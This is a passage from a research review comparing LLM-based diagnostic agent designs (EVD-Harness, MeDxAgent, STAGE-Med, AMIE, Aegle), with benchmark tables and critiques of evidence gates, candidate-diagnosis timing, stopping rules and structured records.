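3. The model proposes a diagnosis or chooses to wait. It sees the entire ledger, but only the system's last two actions.
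4. If the model proposes a diagnosis, a second call, the evidence witness, reviews it in a separate context. The witness explains which findings favour the proposal over its rivals, names any missing information that could change the choice, and votes to accept or wait. It has to cite passages from the ledger.
5. A program checks that each cited passage appears word for word in the entry it names. If the witness has accepted the diagnosis but a citation fails, the system gets one chance to correct it.
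6. The system releases the diagnosis or waits for the next finding.

The ledger serves as the evidence section of a shared record. New findings enter it automatically, so no agent can add an interpretation.

The rule for releasing a diagnosis at turn *t* is

V(t) = S(t) × 1[∅ ≠ Q(t) ⊆ P(t)]

S(t) is 1 if the witness accepts the diagnosis, explains the distinguishing evidence and finds no gap that could change the choice, and 0 otherwise. Q(t) is the set of citations the witness gives, and P(t) is the set of all valid citations to the ledger. The expression in brackets equals 1 if the witness gives at least one citation and all of them are valid, and 0 otherwise. The system releases the first diagnosis for which V(t) = 1. If that never happens, the case ends without an answer.

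The findings in this table come from the case of the man with the fungus ball in his ear, whose decisive finding came at turn 9. The witness's replies are invented.

| Proposal | Witness's reply | Citation | S | Citation valid | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus ball, turn 7 | Wait: nobody has looked at the material under a microscope | Entry 7, "muddy clay-like substance" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fungus ball, turn 9 | Accept: the fungal threads rule out the rivals | Entry 9, "branching fungal threads" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
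| The same, after correction | Accept | Entry 9, "tangled mass of branched hyphae" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At turn 7 the proposed diagnosis is correct and the quotation is genuine, but the system withholds the diagnosis because the evidence doesn't yet establish it. At turn 9 the witness first paraphrases the finding, and the program rejects the citation because the laboratory wrote "hyphae". The corrected citation passes, and the system releases the diagnosis.

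### Results for five models

Each cell gives the percentage for the model alone, then with EVD-Harness. "Changed by order" is the share of cases whose outcome changed when the researchers reshuffled the findings. "Misled" is the share of cases in which the model gave a particular wrong diagnosis after a strong misleading finding and before the correcting evidence arrived.

| Model | Accuracy | Premature | No answer | Changed by order | Misled |
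|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 | 37.4 → 1.8 | 54.4 → 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9 → 68.4 | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 | 33.0 → 2.0 | 66.4 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 → 62.9 | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 | 28.5 → 4.5 | 33.0 → 6.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 | 32.1 → 0.9 | 49.1 → 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2 → 85.3 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 | 44.5 → 2.9 | 27.4 → 6.9 |

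Accuracy here counts unanswered cases as wrong, so a system can raise it by answering more often. That explains most of the jump for Claude Opus 4.8. When it gave a diagnosis without the harness, it was right about 85% of the time, and the harness raised this to 93%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right in about 70% of the cases it answered, with or without the harness. Its whole gain came from cases it had previously left unanswered, though these may have been harder. The other three models answered early much less often and were right more often when they did answer, which is what a gate on diagnosis should achieve.

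The baselines should be treated with some caution. Without the harness, Kimi-K2.6 diagnosed early about three times as often in this baseline run as in the main MedEVM experiment, and it left 5.3% of cases unanswered instead of 31%. Feng and colleagues' appendix describes the two runs in much the same way, so the difference has no obvious cause. Compared with the main experiment, Kimi-K2.6 with the harness answered early slightly more often but left far fewer cases unanswered. The main experiment's figures also imply that Qwen3.8-27B got about 66% of all cases right without the harness, which would reduce its gain from 15 points to 9.

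#### Order and misleading findings

The last two columns measure bias directly, which accuracy can't do. Reordering changed at most 4.5% of outcomes with the harness, compared with 28.5% to 44.5% without it.

Part of this drop occurred because the models became more consistent in general. Feng and colleagues also repeated a finding, reworded one, or added an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather. These changes altered 8.3% to 31.7% of outcomes without the harness and 1.1% to 3.8% with it. However, a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Qwen3-32B with the harness failed 37.1% of cases, but reordering the findings changed only 4.5% of outcomes, so it must have failed most of those cases regardless of the order.

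The figures for misleading findings, which count only wrong diagnoses given before the correcting evidence arrived, fell by more than 70% in every model. A system that waits longer to diagnose does better on this measure almost automatically. The drop is good evidence that the harness reduces premature closure on a false lead, but it doesn't establish how much the false lead still influences the model once the correcting evidence has arrived.

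### Which parts did the work?

Feng and colleagues tested the harness on a subset of 200 cases with the library, the witness or both removed. The table gives accuracy in percent. The column for the model alone comes from a separate comparison in their appendix. That comparison appears to use the same 200 cases, because its figures for the harness without library or witness match those from the first test.

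| Model | Model alone | Harness, neither part | Witness only | Library only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5 | 57.5 | 63.0 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.0 | 46.5 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.5 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 86.5 |

Removing the library lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the witness lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0. With both removed, four of the five models did slightly worse than they did alone on the same 200 cases. The ledger by itself therefore seems to add little accuracy, which makes sense because a model working alone in MedEVM also sees every finding so far. The ledger's main use is to give the witness numbered entries to cite. No experiment removed only the citation check, so its own contribution is unknown.

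Claude Opus 4.8 is the exception, and it accounts for the largest headline figure. Its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 46.5% when it could see only its last two actions, and to 75.0% with the harness's response format and method of updating the case. Those changes mostly got the model to stop waiting, and involved neither medical knowledge nor any check on the evidence.

The witness was poor at preventing premature diagnoses without the library. With the witness alone, the other four models still diagnosed prematurely in 39.5% to 63.0% of cases. With the library alone and no review of the proposals, they did so in 19.5% to 27.0%. A reviewer can't detect that a finding is missing without information about which finding separates the two diseases.

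The choice and arrangement of library pages also affect accuracy. Adding three random pages raised accuracy by one point. Choosing pages by their similarity to the case helped more, and arranging those same pages by pairs of competing diagnoses added another 4.0 to 6.0 points. The random pages cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's early wrong answers from 39.5% to 17.0% of cases but barely changed its accuracy. Most of the prevented errors must have become later errors or unanswered cases, so a fall in premature diagnoses is not enough to show that a gate works.

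### How far to trust the witness

The witness runs on the same model that wrote the proposal it reviews. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this arrangement on questions about medical images. Six models judged proposed answers in a fresh context and accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. All six were more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. Having the models solve the question again without seeing the proposed answer didn't help much, since 79.0% of these attempts repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it.

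A narrower check worked better. The model first named a visible feature that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, then looked for that feature without knowing which answer was under review. What it saw determined the verdict. An early version of this check overturned 23.9% of the accepted answers that were wrong, but also 12.1% of those that were correct. The models were fairly small and worked with images, so these rates may not carry over to EVD-Harness. But the result agrees with the ablations, in which the witness did best when it had specific distinguishing findings to look for.

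A different model might make a better witness. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also finds that models are more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and that a dissimilar model checks more reliably. It would be easy to test a witness from a different developer in EVD-Harness.

The citation check is more dependable, but it establishes only that a quotation appears in the record. It catches an invented quotation, but it would accept the fungus-ball patient's "gradually increasing hearing loss" as evidence for a diagnosis, although many ear diseases cause it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer questions from clinical guidelines and support each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.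 Better passages from the same guideline sections raised that share to 85.1%, so most of the claims were sound and the quotations were incomplete. The check also can't detect a false entry in the record. If an agent had written "pain unrelated to exertion" without asking, a witness that quoted it exactly would still pass.

The effect of requiring citations also depends on which decisions need them. In *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), a system that diagnoses problems through dialogue, one agent supplies the default diagnosis, and a second agent can replace it only by citing an observation that passes a separate check. This guards against changing a diagnosis without new evidence, but because the default needs no such support, the rule would also protect a premature diagnosis.

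### Gates that don't need a library

A system can also try to judge from the agent's behavior whether it has gathered enough evidence. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a gate that allows a diagnosis when the agent's probabilities are concentrated on a few diagnoses and it has consulted enough sections of the patient's record. Both requirements loosen as the case goes on. In one case of intestinal bleeding, a negative scan misled an agent, which tried to finish after consulting about a third of the record. The gate blocked it, and after further checks the agent correctly diagnosed Meckel's diverticulum, a pouch in the small intestine.

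Across seven models and three sets of 100 cases, adding this gate raised multiple-choice accuracy by 0 to 18 points, with a median of 2. Many of these differences could be due to chance. The gate checks for confidence and a kind of completeness, but neither establishes that the evidence is sufficient for the diagnosis, so an agent that has read everything and is confident in a wrong answer would pass.

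Wu and Rus trust the agent's confidence less, and trained a separate program on past patients to estimate the chance that the agent's current diagnosis is wrong. Their stopping rule, CROS, accepts the diagnosis if the estimate is low enough and otherwise runs the next test the agent has proposed. If the estimate is still too high at a set limit, the case goes to further review. The program distinguished right from wrong diagnoses much better (AUROC 0.853) than the agent's own signal that it was ready to stop (AUROC 0.552, near chance).

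The designers set targets of diagnosing at least 70% of patients and being wrong in at most 25% of those diagnoses. Without the first target, a system could look safe by diagnosing almost no one. On 367 patients, CROS diagnosed 78.8% and was wrong in 16.9% of those, while the agent deciding for itself when to stop diagnosed everyone and was wrong in 30.8%. CROS also used fewer than half as many tests. But Wu and Rus had already seen these patients' diagnoses while developing the method, and this version of the rule met both targets in only six of 20 other divisions of the development data. They present the results as exploratory.

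### When the system refuses

Withholding a diagnosis helps only if the system can then do something useful, such as gather more evidence. Feng and colleagues also ran EVD-Harness on multiple-choice cases that supplied all the evidence at once, so waiting could not bring in any more. The full system scored 2.2 to 7.8 points lower than the version without a witness. Refused answers counted as wrong, and the witness evidently refused many correct ones.

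In a consultation, refusing to release a diagnosis could lead to a question or a referral. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models the same 200 sets of evidence and let them diagnose, ask for more information or pass the case on. The models disagreed about what to do in 137 of the 200 cases. For the model they examined most closely, from the Qwen family, the options to ask or pass the case on prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some right ones. Giving that model targeted information had a clearer effect on whether it then made a diagnosis than on whether the diagnosis was right.

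For the man with burning in his chest, a library page comparing reflux with angina would list exertion as a distinguishing factor. The witness would find nothing about exertion in the ledger and withhold the diagnosis of reflux, even if all eight fields of the symptom checklist were full. EVD-Harness would then wait for the next finding. In MedEVM, the next finding arrives on schedule, but this man won't mention the hill unless someone asks. Feng and colleagues leave active questioning to future work. To help this man, the system would have to turn the gap the witness identified into the next question, so it would have to compare diagnoses while still taking the history.

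## Should agents consider diagnoses while they gather evidence?

Agents that avoid considering diagnoses until the history is complete may miss good questions, because these often come from a guess about the answer. For example, a doctor who suspects angina will ask a man with burning in his chest whether it comes on when he walks uphill. But an early guess can also lead agents to overlook other questions. Experiments with agents give both concerns some support. Candidate diagnoses helped slightly when a system began using them after several general questions, but did great harm when it used them almost from the start.

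### How doctors use early guesses

In the 1970s, Elstein and colleagues studied physicians and students who thought aloud while interviewing people trained to play patients. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, the physicians formed one or a few hypotheses early, then gathered information to confirm or refute them. Students worked the same way, but experts had better hypotheses. An agent that is free to form hypotheses will therefore gain little if it never considers the correct diagnosis.

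Critics doubted that doctors diagnose by testing hypotheses. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire, who argued in 1985 that a diagnosis that "pops" into a doctor's head within moments looks more like pattern-matching than hypothesis testing, and notes that Elstein also later became a severe critic of the theory. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* similarly describes most diagnostic reasoning in general practice as intuitive, with some evidence of hypothesis testing in complex cases. But a doctor who matches patterns also has a diagnosis in mind early, so the criticism does little to support a ban on early diagnoses.

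Another argument for forming hypotheses doesn't depend on how doctors think. A question is more useful the more its answer would change the probabilities of the diagnoses. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent gives angina a 20% chance and reflux an 80% chance. Walking uphill brings on the pain in 80% of angina patients and 10% of reflux patients, while spicy food makes it worse in 40% of angina patients and 50% of reflux patients. Asking about walking uphill is therefore more useful than asking about spicy food.

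| Question | Chance of angina after "yes" | Chance of angina after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Does it start when you walk uphill? | 67% | 5% |
| Does spicy food make it worse? | 17% | 23% |

The first question is far more useful, but an agent can't know that without at least two diagnoses to compare. A designer could make the comparison in advance and add a question about exertion to a chest pain form, but this would work only for complaints and diseases the designer had foreseen.

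Trials in general practice suggest that early hypotheses can help. In a randomised trial with computer-simulated patients, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) found that general practitioners diagnosed more accurately when they received suggestions early (*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*). *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* describes how such suggestions worked in a study with actors. The doctor entered the patient's main problem, and the software listed possible diagnoses suited to the patient's age and sex. Because the list came from the software, it could include a disease the doctor hadn't thought of.

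*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* reviews evidence on both sides. General practitioners who formed several hypotheses early asked more questions and wrote more complete, less biased notes. However, the hypotheses doctors consider also determine which information they leave out and how they interpret the rest. Doctors were less likely to detect a disease they considered late or not at all, even when they received evidence for it. This is a problem both for agents that guess early and for agents that gather all the evidence before considering any diagnosis, since the latter consider every disease late.

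### Trials of debiasing

Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by training clinicians to notice biases, making them reflect on their reasoning, or giving them checklists, with mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them, and then made fewer errors on written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. But Sherbino found that training medical students in cognitive forcing strategies, which prompt a switch from intuition to deliberate analysis, didn't reduce their errors on computer-based cases. Jenkins's cases were designed to provoke specific cognitive errors, which may have made the training look more useful than it would be in a clinic.

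Reflection has some of the better results. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* reports that reflective reasoning improved residents' accuracy, with odds ratios of 2.31 in the first year of training and 2.03 in the second. If a resident was right half the time without reflection, an odds ratio of 2 would mean they were right two-thirds of the time with it. The benefit may be limited to difficult cases.

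Reasoning checklists also start from a diagnosis the clinician already has. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* gives the example of TWED (threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors), which prompts doctors to question their first diagnosis, look for other possibilities and check that they have enough evidence. Because these methods allow an early hypothesis but have doctors question it, they offer more support for a record that lists competing diagnoses than for one that hides them, although none of the trials compared the two.

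### When candidate diagnoses guide the questions

*MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of letting an agent use candidate diagnoses to choose its questions. The study used 4,421 cases in 20 specialties from five public collections. A simulated patient answers only from the case description and replies "I don't know" when the description doesn't cover the question. After each answer, a diagnosis agent lists three candidates with confidence scores. The consultation ends when confidence in one candidate reaches 95%, or after 20 turns.

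With GPT-4o, the full system diagnosed 57.4% of cases correctly, compared with 47.1% for a simple baseline and 66.8% for the same model when it saw the whole case at once. Showing the three candidate diagnoses from turn 10 to the agent that asks the questions accounted for only 1.1 points of the 10.3-point gain over the baseline. Asking for age and sex first and telling that agent how many questions it had left added 4.6 points, and four further agents together added another 4.6.

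The 1.1-point gain depends on how the cases are weighted. Sanghvi and colleagues weight each collection equally, although one has 200 cases and another 1,489. If every case counts equally, the gain is about 0.8 points. Accuracy rose on four collections but fell from 63.3% to 61.1% on the fifth, which consists of published case reports. Two other models also improved on average across the collections, Grok 4.1 by about 0.6 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 3.2 points. The average effect is positive for all three models, but usually small.

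The timing mattered much more.

| When the questioning agent starts to see the candidates | Accuracy | Turns answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| Turn 10 | 52.8% | 60.0% |
| Turn 5 | 50.4% | 60.9% |
| Turn 2 | 34.7% | 68.7% |

The diagnosis agent could revise its candidates freely, because it wrote a new list after every answer from the conversation alone, without seeing its previous list. Accuracy still fell by 17 points when the candidates guided the questions from turn 2. Even when no list is carried forward, an early guess can persist by affecting which evidence is collected. If the first guess leads to several questions about reflux, the next list will be based largely on answers about reflux.

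Sanghvi and colleagues attribute the drop to anchoring, but the change at turn 2 involved the agent's prompt as well as the candidates. The new prompt included an instruction to prioritise objective evidence such as laboratory tests, scans and biopsies. It left out two useful instructions from the old one, to change the subject after repeated "I don't know" replies and to explore different areas periodically. An agent that asks for biopsy results on the second turn will do badly whether or not it is anchored. The higher share of unanswered questions is consistent with this explanation.

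A separate experiment gives clearer evidence of steering. Evidence Gap, one of the four additional agents, lists missing information that would help distinguish the candidate diagnoses. When the researchers added it alone, the patient could answer more of the questions, but accuracy fell from 52.8% to 50.6%. Sanghvi and colleagues found that the agent tended to look for evidence to confirm the leading diagnosis, so when that diagnosis was wrong, the system kept collecting details about the wrong disease.

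The same agent was useful in the full system, where removing it lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 55.5%. The full system also drew candidate diagnoses from ten physician agents and a medical database, and Sanghvi and colleagues suggest that this wider range kept the questions from concentrating on one disease. The most valuable of the four was a summariser that condensed the conversation for the diagnosis agent. On its own, it added 2.1 percentage points when it wrote a paragraph and 1.8 when it filled in a structured form, so the structure brought no extra accuracy.

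If the correct diagnosis isn't among an agent's candidates, asking questions that distinguish between those candidates won't identify it. At the end of the full system's consultations, the three candidates included the correct diagnosis in 68.0% of cases. In the remaining cases, an agent could have asked good questions and still only distinguished between three wrong diagnoses.

### An independent search for missed diagnoses

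STAGE-Med, a system described by Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Med*, addresses that problem with an agent that works separately from the others. Three specialist agents form a council. One asks about the patient's history, another orders laboratory tests, and the third orders scans. They share a record that Li and colleagues write as

Sₜ = (Gₜ, Oₜ, ŷₜ, B)

G is the list of questions and tests already requested, O the results, ŷ the five diagnoses that currently seem most likely, and B the main complaint and basic facts about the patient. The specialists see the five diagnoses when they choose what to request next. After each result, the system regenerates the diagnoses from the consultation so far.

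A fourth agent, the global agent, can ask any question or order any test. It keeps its own record and doesn't see the council's findings or candidates, so the council can't anchor it. At the end, the system combines the two lists of five. Each diagnosis receives

score = 1/(60 + rank on the council's list) + 1/(60 + rank on the global agent's list)

and a list that doesn't include the diagnosis contributes nothing. A diagnosis that comes fifth on both lists scores 2/65, or 0.031, while one that comes first on a single list scores 1/61, or 0.016. Any diagnosis that both lists contain therefore ranks above every diagnosis that only one contains. The global agent can add a disease the council missed, but the disease will appear below all the shared ones.

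Li and colleagues tested the system on 500 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from Boston. The agents could obtain information only from the first day in hospital. Each could take six steps, and all ran on Qwen2.5-72B. A case counted as correct if the patient's main diagnosis was in the same category as one of the system's five final diagnoses. The table averages the scores for broad and narrower disease categories.

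| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Main complaint only, no questions or tests | 31.4% |
| Global agent alone | 34.5% |
| Three unrestricted agents | 35.5% |
| Council alone | 38.4% |
| Four unrestricted agents | 38.3% |
| Council and global agent | 43.6% |

Assigning areas to the three specialists raised their score 2.9 points above that of three unrestricted agents. Adding the global agent raised it another 5.2 points. Having a fourth agent doesn't alone explain that gain, because four unrestricted agents scored only 38.3% with the same method of merging lists. The complete system also used about half as much text as those four agents. Combining assigned areas with an independent search seems to help, though the best score is only 12.2 points above a guess based on the main complaint.

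The experiments don't isolate the effect of the running list of candidate diagnoses. Li and colleagues never removed it from the council's record, and they never showed it to the global agent to test whether independence matters. They also didn't measure premature commitment, since each agent works until it reaches its step limit. Agents could get results only for tests the hospital had performed, so the available evidence already reflected what the patient's real doctors had suspected.

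### Reopening the record

Aegle's freeze stops agents from adjusting the findings to fit a diagnosis, but it also keeps out findings that agents would look for only after suspecting one. For the woman with belly pain, the possibility of ectopic pregnancy was a reason to ask about her period and order a pregnancy test, but agents couldn't add either result to the frozen record. A doctor would add both and reconsider the diagnosis.

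One version of Google's AMIE, a conversational medical system, is designed to change its assessment over several visits. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) describe its two agents in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. One talks to the patient, and the other plans care from clinical guidelines. The agents share a record with a patient summary, a current list of diagnoses and a management plan. The system updates all three during each conversation and carries them over to the next visit.

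*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, the 2026 journal version of the study, includes the instructions for these updates. The summary has separate fields for symptoms the patient has confirmed and denied, and the agent can enter "N/A" where it has no information. This avoids one of Aegle's weaknesses, confusing missing information with a negative finding. The instructions also require the agent to record how the illness has changed between visits.

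AMIE's method of revising diagnoses has risks of its own. Unlike the diagnosis agent in MeDxAgent, AMIE sees its current list of diagnoses when it writes the next one, so a first guess can directly influence later ones. Its instructions also allow it to drop the alternatives once a diagnosis is "confirmed". In Newman-Toker's case of a brain tumour mistaken for vasculitis, AMIE could have accepted the first biopsy as confirmation and dropped tumours from its list just as new scans began to suggest one.

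Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases, each with three visits that included new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment. Overall, specialists rated AMIE's management plans at least as good as the physicians'. On the first visit, they considered 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate and 74% of the physicians'. These ratings show that a system with an updatable record can perform well over several visits, but they don't establish that updating the record was the reason.

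The journal version comes closer with a simulated experiment. The researchers added the state updates together with a procedure in which the agent plans, drafts and refines each reply. When the system ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an LLM judge rated the list of diagnoses appropriate in 84.7% of visits without these additions and 89.7% with them. On the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 97.0% and 97.3%. Stronger models may need less of this help, though scores so close to 100% leave little room for improvement. The experiment also doesn't show the effect of the updates alone, because they were tested together with the other changes to how the agent replied.

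Agents could reopen a clinical record without losing the protection of a freeze if they could add dated entries but not alter old ones. A favoured diagnosis then couldn't lead them to rewrite what the patient had already reported. Each new entry could also show which diagnoses the agents were considering when they asked for it, since a question asked to confirm appendicitis deserves more suspicion than one asked at the start. Reopening would need a limit, because some models in MedEVM kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient, and letting any open question reopen the record would give them another reason to wait.

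### Gating only the commitment

A middle design lets agents see and revise tentative diagnoses while they take the history, but blocks them from giving a final diagnosis until the evidence passes a test. The clearest example is another version of AMIE, which can also interpret photographs, heart tracings and medical documents. Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, describe how it works:

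1. The system asks some initial questions before it forms any diagnosis.
2. It then keeps an internal list of possible diagnoses, which the patient doesn't see, and a list of gaps in its knowledge. Both lists guide its next questions, and it updates them as answers arrive.
3. A call to the language model decides whether the information is sufficient to move on.
4. The system asks further questions to support or refute the diagnoses on its list.
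5. A second decision determines whether it may present the diagnoses to the patient.

Questioning therefore continues after the first gate, and new answers can still change the list. The man with burning in his chest would have a reasonable chance of a correct diagnosis, because if the internal list contained both reflux and angina, the fourth step would call for a question about exertion. But a model decides when to pass each gate, and models often misjudge when they have enough evidence.

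The four systems differ in when diagnoses can influence the questions and in what ends the questioning.

| System | When agents see candidate diagnoses | How the candidates change | What ends the questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegle | After the evidence is frozen | No list during questioning | All mandatory fields are full |
| MeDxAgent | From turn 10 | New list after every answer | 95% confidence or 20 turns |
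| STAGE-Med | Throughout, for the three specialists | New list after every result | Six steps per agent |
| AMIE with images | After some initial questions | Updated during the conversation | The model judges the evidence sufficient |

Saab and colleagues compared the complete procedure with the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, given simpler instructions. In simulated consultations scored by an LLM, the share of cases with a correct first diagnosis rose from 89% to 98% with clinical documents, from 75% to 84% on one set of skin photographs, and from 20% to 28% with heart tracings. The simpler version had neither the gates nor the questions based on uncertainty, so the gains could come from either. The researchers also had AMIE and primary care physicians consult with actors in 105 scenarios, and AMIE diagnosed more accurately overall. That comparison is even weaker evidence about the gates,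 because the physicians differed from AMIE in much more than the gates.

An experiment could separate the effects of showing candidate diagnoses and gating the final diagnosis by testing one model in all four combinations, with the same patients and the same number of questions. Given the results from MeDxAgent, the versions that show candidates should start with general questions, but the prompts should otherwise be identical. Besides measuring accuracy, the researchers would need to count the questions that could have overturned the leading diagnosis and the cases in which the correct diagnosis never appeared on the list of candidates.

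## Does a structured record improve diagnosis over free dialogue?

Aegle, a system whose shared record keeps evidence separate from diagnosis, diagnosed more patients correctly than two discussion systems running on the same language model. But Aegle also asked more questions, and the experiment meant to isolate the record's effect seems to have removed the rest of the system too. In studies that test structure more directly, structure improved diagnosis slightly or not at all, except when the record also linked each finding to the diagnoses it supports.

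### Aegle's diagnoses

Chen and colleagues tested Aegle on two collections of Chinese hospital records. ClinicalBench has 1,500 cases from 24 departments and covers 150 diseases. RAPID-IPN has 322 patients with abdominal pain, treated at one hospital between 2018 and 2024. A simulated patient used each case file to answer questions, so every system had to interview the patient before making a diagnosis.

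All the systems in the matched comparison ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. Two of the methods used a single model. Step-by-step prompting has the model reason in stages, and tree-of-thought prompting has it develop several lines of reasoning and choose between them. The other two, MedAgents and MDAgents, were discussion systems. The table gives diagnostic accuracy and average interview length on ClinicalBench. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy for the patients with abdominal pain.

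| Method | Accuracy | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 25.60% | 20.50 |
| MDAgents | 25.73% | 6.59 |
| Tree-of-thought prompting | 38.00% | 7.37 |
| MedAgents | 39.20% | 6.96 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 39.60% | 6.40 |
| Aegle | 46.93% | 10.16 |

Aegle got 110 more cases right than step-by-step prompting, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Its lead over the base model was much larger, at 21.33 percentage points, but this is weak evidence that the record helps, because step-by-step prompting achieved about two-thirds of that improvement with a single model.

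The results for free discussion are mixed. MedAgents did about as well as step-by-step prompting, while MDAgents did no better than the base model. Both systems were built to answer questions about a complete case, so they may be poor examples of what agents could achieve by talking freely during an interview. A better comparison for Aegle would have been its own agents using a chat instead of the record.

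Aegle's interviews were also 38% to 59% longer than those of every other method except the base model. More turns don't guarantee a better diagnosis, since the base model took the most and did worst. But a system that asks sensible questions will probably do better with ten turns than with six, whether or not it keeps a structured record.

### The quality of the notes

Chen and colleagues mostly evaluated the notes that the systems wrote. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored these notes on several rubrics. IDEA measures how complete and coherent the clinical reasoning is, and the SOAP rubric measures how well the note meets that format's standards.

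| Method | IDEA, ClinicalBench | SOAP, ClinicalBench | IDEA, abdominal pain | SOAP, abdominal pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 50.51 | 38.64 | 54.35 | 47.39 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 64.72 | 60.34 | 65.61 | 61.89 |
| Tree-of-thought prompting | 66.53 | 62.34 | 67.58 | 63.96 |
| MDAgents | 68.41 | 56.45 | 66.58 | 60.98 |
| MedAgents | 59.85 | 54.48 | 61.51 | 57.19 |
| Aegle | 72.78 | 63.02 | 71.52 | 63.92 |

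Aegle led on IDEA by about four points in both collections. On the SOAP rubric it nearly tied with tree-of-thought prompting, scoring 0.68 points higher on ClinicalBench and 0.04 lower on the abdominal-pain cases. A single model therefore did about as well on the SOAP rubric as a system built around a SOAP record. Readability scores were also close, with MDAgents slightly ahead of Aegle in both collections.

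Methods that produced better notes did not reliably produce more accurate diagnoses. MDAgents had the second-highest IDEA score on ClinicalBench, nearly 18 points above the base model, but its diagnostic accuracy was the same. Tree-of-thought prompting scored higher than step-by-step prompting on both rubrics but got slightly fewer diagnoses right.

The SOAP rubric helps to explain this. Of its 100 points, Chen and colleagues give 4 for the preliminary diagnoses and 15 for advice on behaviour, diet and exercise. Another 17 go to risk factors, complications, adherence to treatment and family support, and Aegle instructs its agents to cover these same topics in the diagnostic discussion. A system can therefore score well by following its format instructions, even if it diagnoses the wrong disease.

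To check the judge, Chen and colleagues had licensed physicians score 150 notes from each collection with the same rubrics. The correlations between the physicians' scores and the judge's were 0.862 and 0.840 for IDEA, 0.664 and 0.625 for readability, and in between for the SOAP rubric.

These figures are respectable, but the notes all came from three models running alone (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max), and none came from Aegle. The three models' average IDEA scores on ClinicalBench ranged from 41 to 62. With a range that wide, a judge can achieve a high correlation by telling good notes from bad ones. It may still be unable to rank two systems a point or two apart, and it might favour Aegle's style more than physicians would.

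### What the ablation removed

Chen and colleagues also ran four ablations, each meant to remove one component of Aegle. Removing the structured record reduced the quality of the notes most. On ClinicalBench, it lowered the IDEA score by 22.27 points and the SOAP rubric score by 24.38, and it lengthened the interviews by about ten turns. Chen and colleagues conclude that separating evidence from diagnosis is essential.

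That conclusion depends on what was left of the system after the record was removed. The reported losses are the same as the gaps between Aegle and the base model running alone.

| Measure | Loss without the record | Gap between Aegle and DeepSeek-V3.2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA, ClinicalBench | 22.27 | 72.78 − 50.51 = 22.27 |
| SOAP, ClinicalBench | 24.38 | 63.02 − 38.64 = 24.38 |
| IDEA, abdominal pain | 17.17 | 71.52 − 54.35 = 17.17 |
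| SOAP, abdominal pain | 16.53 | 63.92 − 47.39 = 16.53 |
| Extra turns, ClinicalBench | 10.3 | 20.50 − 10.16 = 10.34 |

The figures for readability, similarity to the hospital's own notes and consultation skills also match, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The "version without the record" was most likely DeepSeek-V3.2 alone, with no orchestrator, specialists or aggregator. If so, the ablation measures the effect of the whole system and can't isolate the record's contribution.

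Much of the loss may not be due to the system. On ClinicalBench, step-by-step prompting recovered 21.70 of the 24.38 points on the SOAP rubric without Aegle's record or its agents. Reasoning alone probably does not explain this, because DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower with its built-in reasoning mode on than with it off. Step-by-step prompting and every other method in the matched comparison also produced notes much closer to the hospital's wording than the base model's notes were. These methods may all have received instructions about the note's format that the base model did not.

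The other three ablations have their own scores, so they are more informative. In one, Aegle asked a fixed list of questions from a textbook on history-taking. Its IDEA score on ClinicalBench fell by 16.08 points, and its interviews grew to about 34 turns. Removing the specialists' separate reasoning lowered the score by 12.34 points, and removing the orchestrator's flexible choice of specialists lowered it by 4.39. Adaptive questions and independent opinions therefore seem to improve the notes of a system that already has a structured record.

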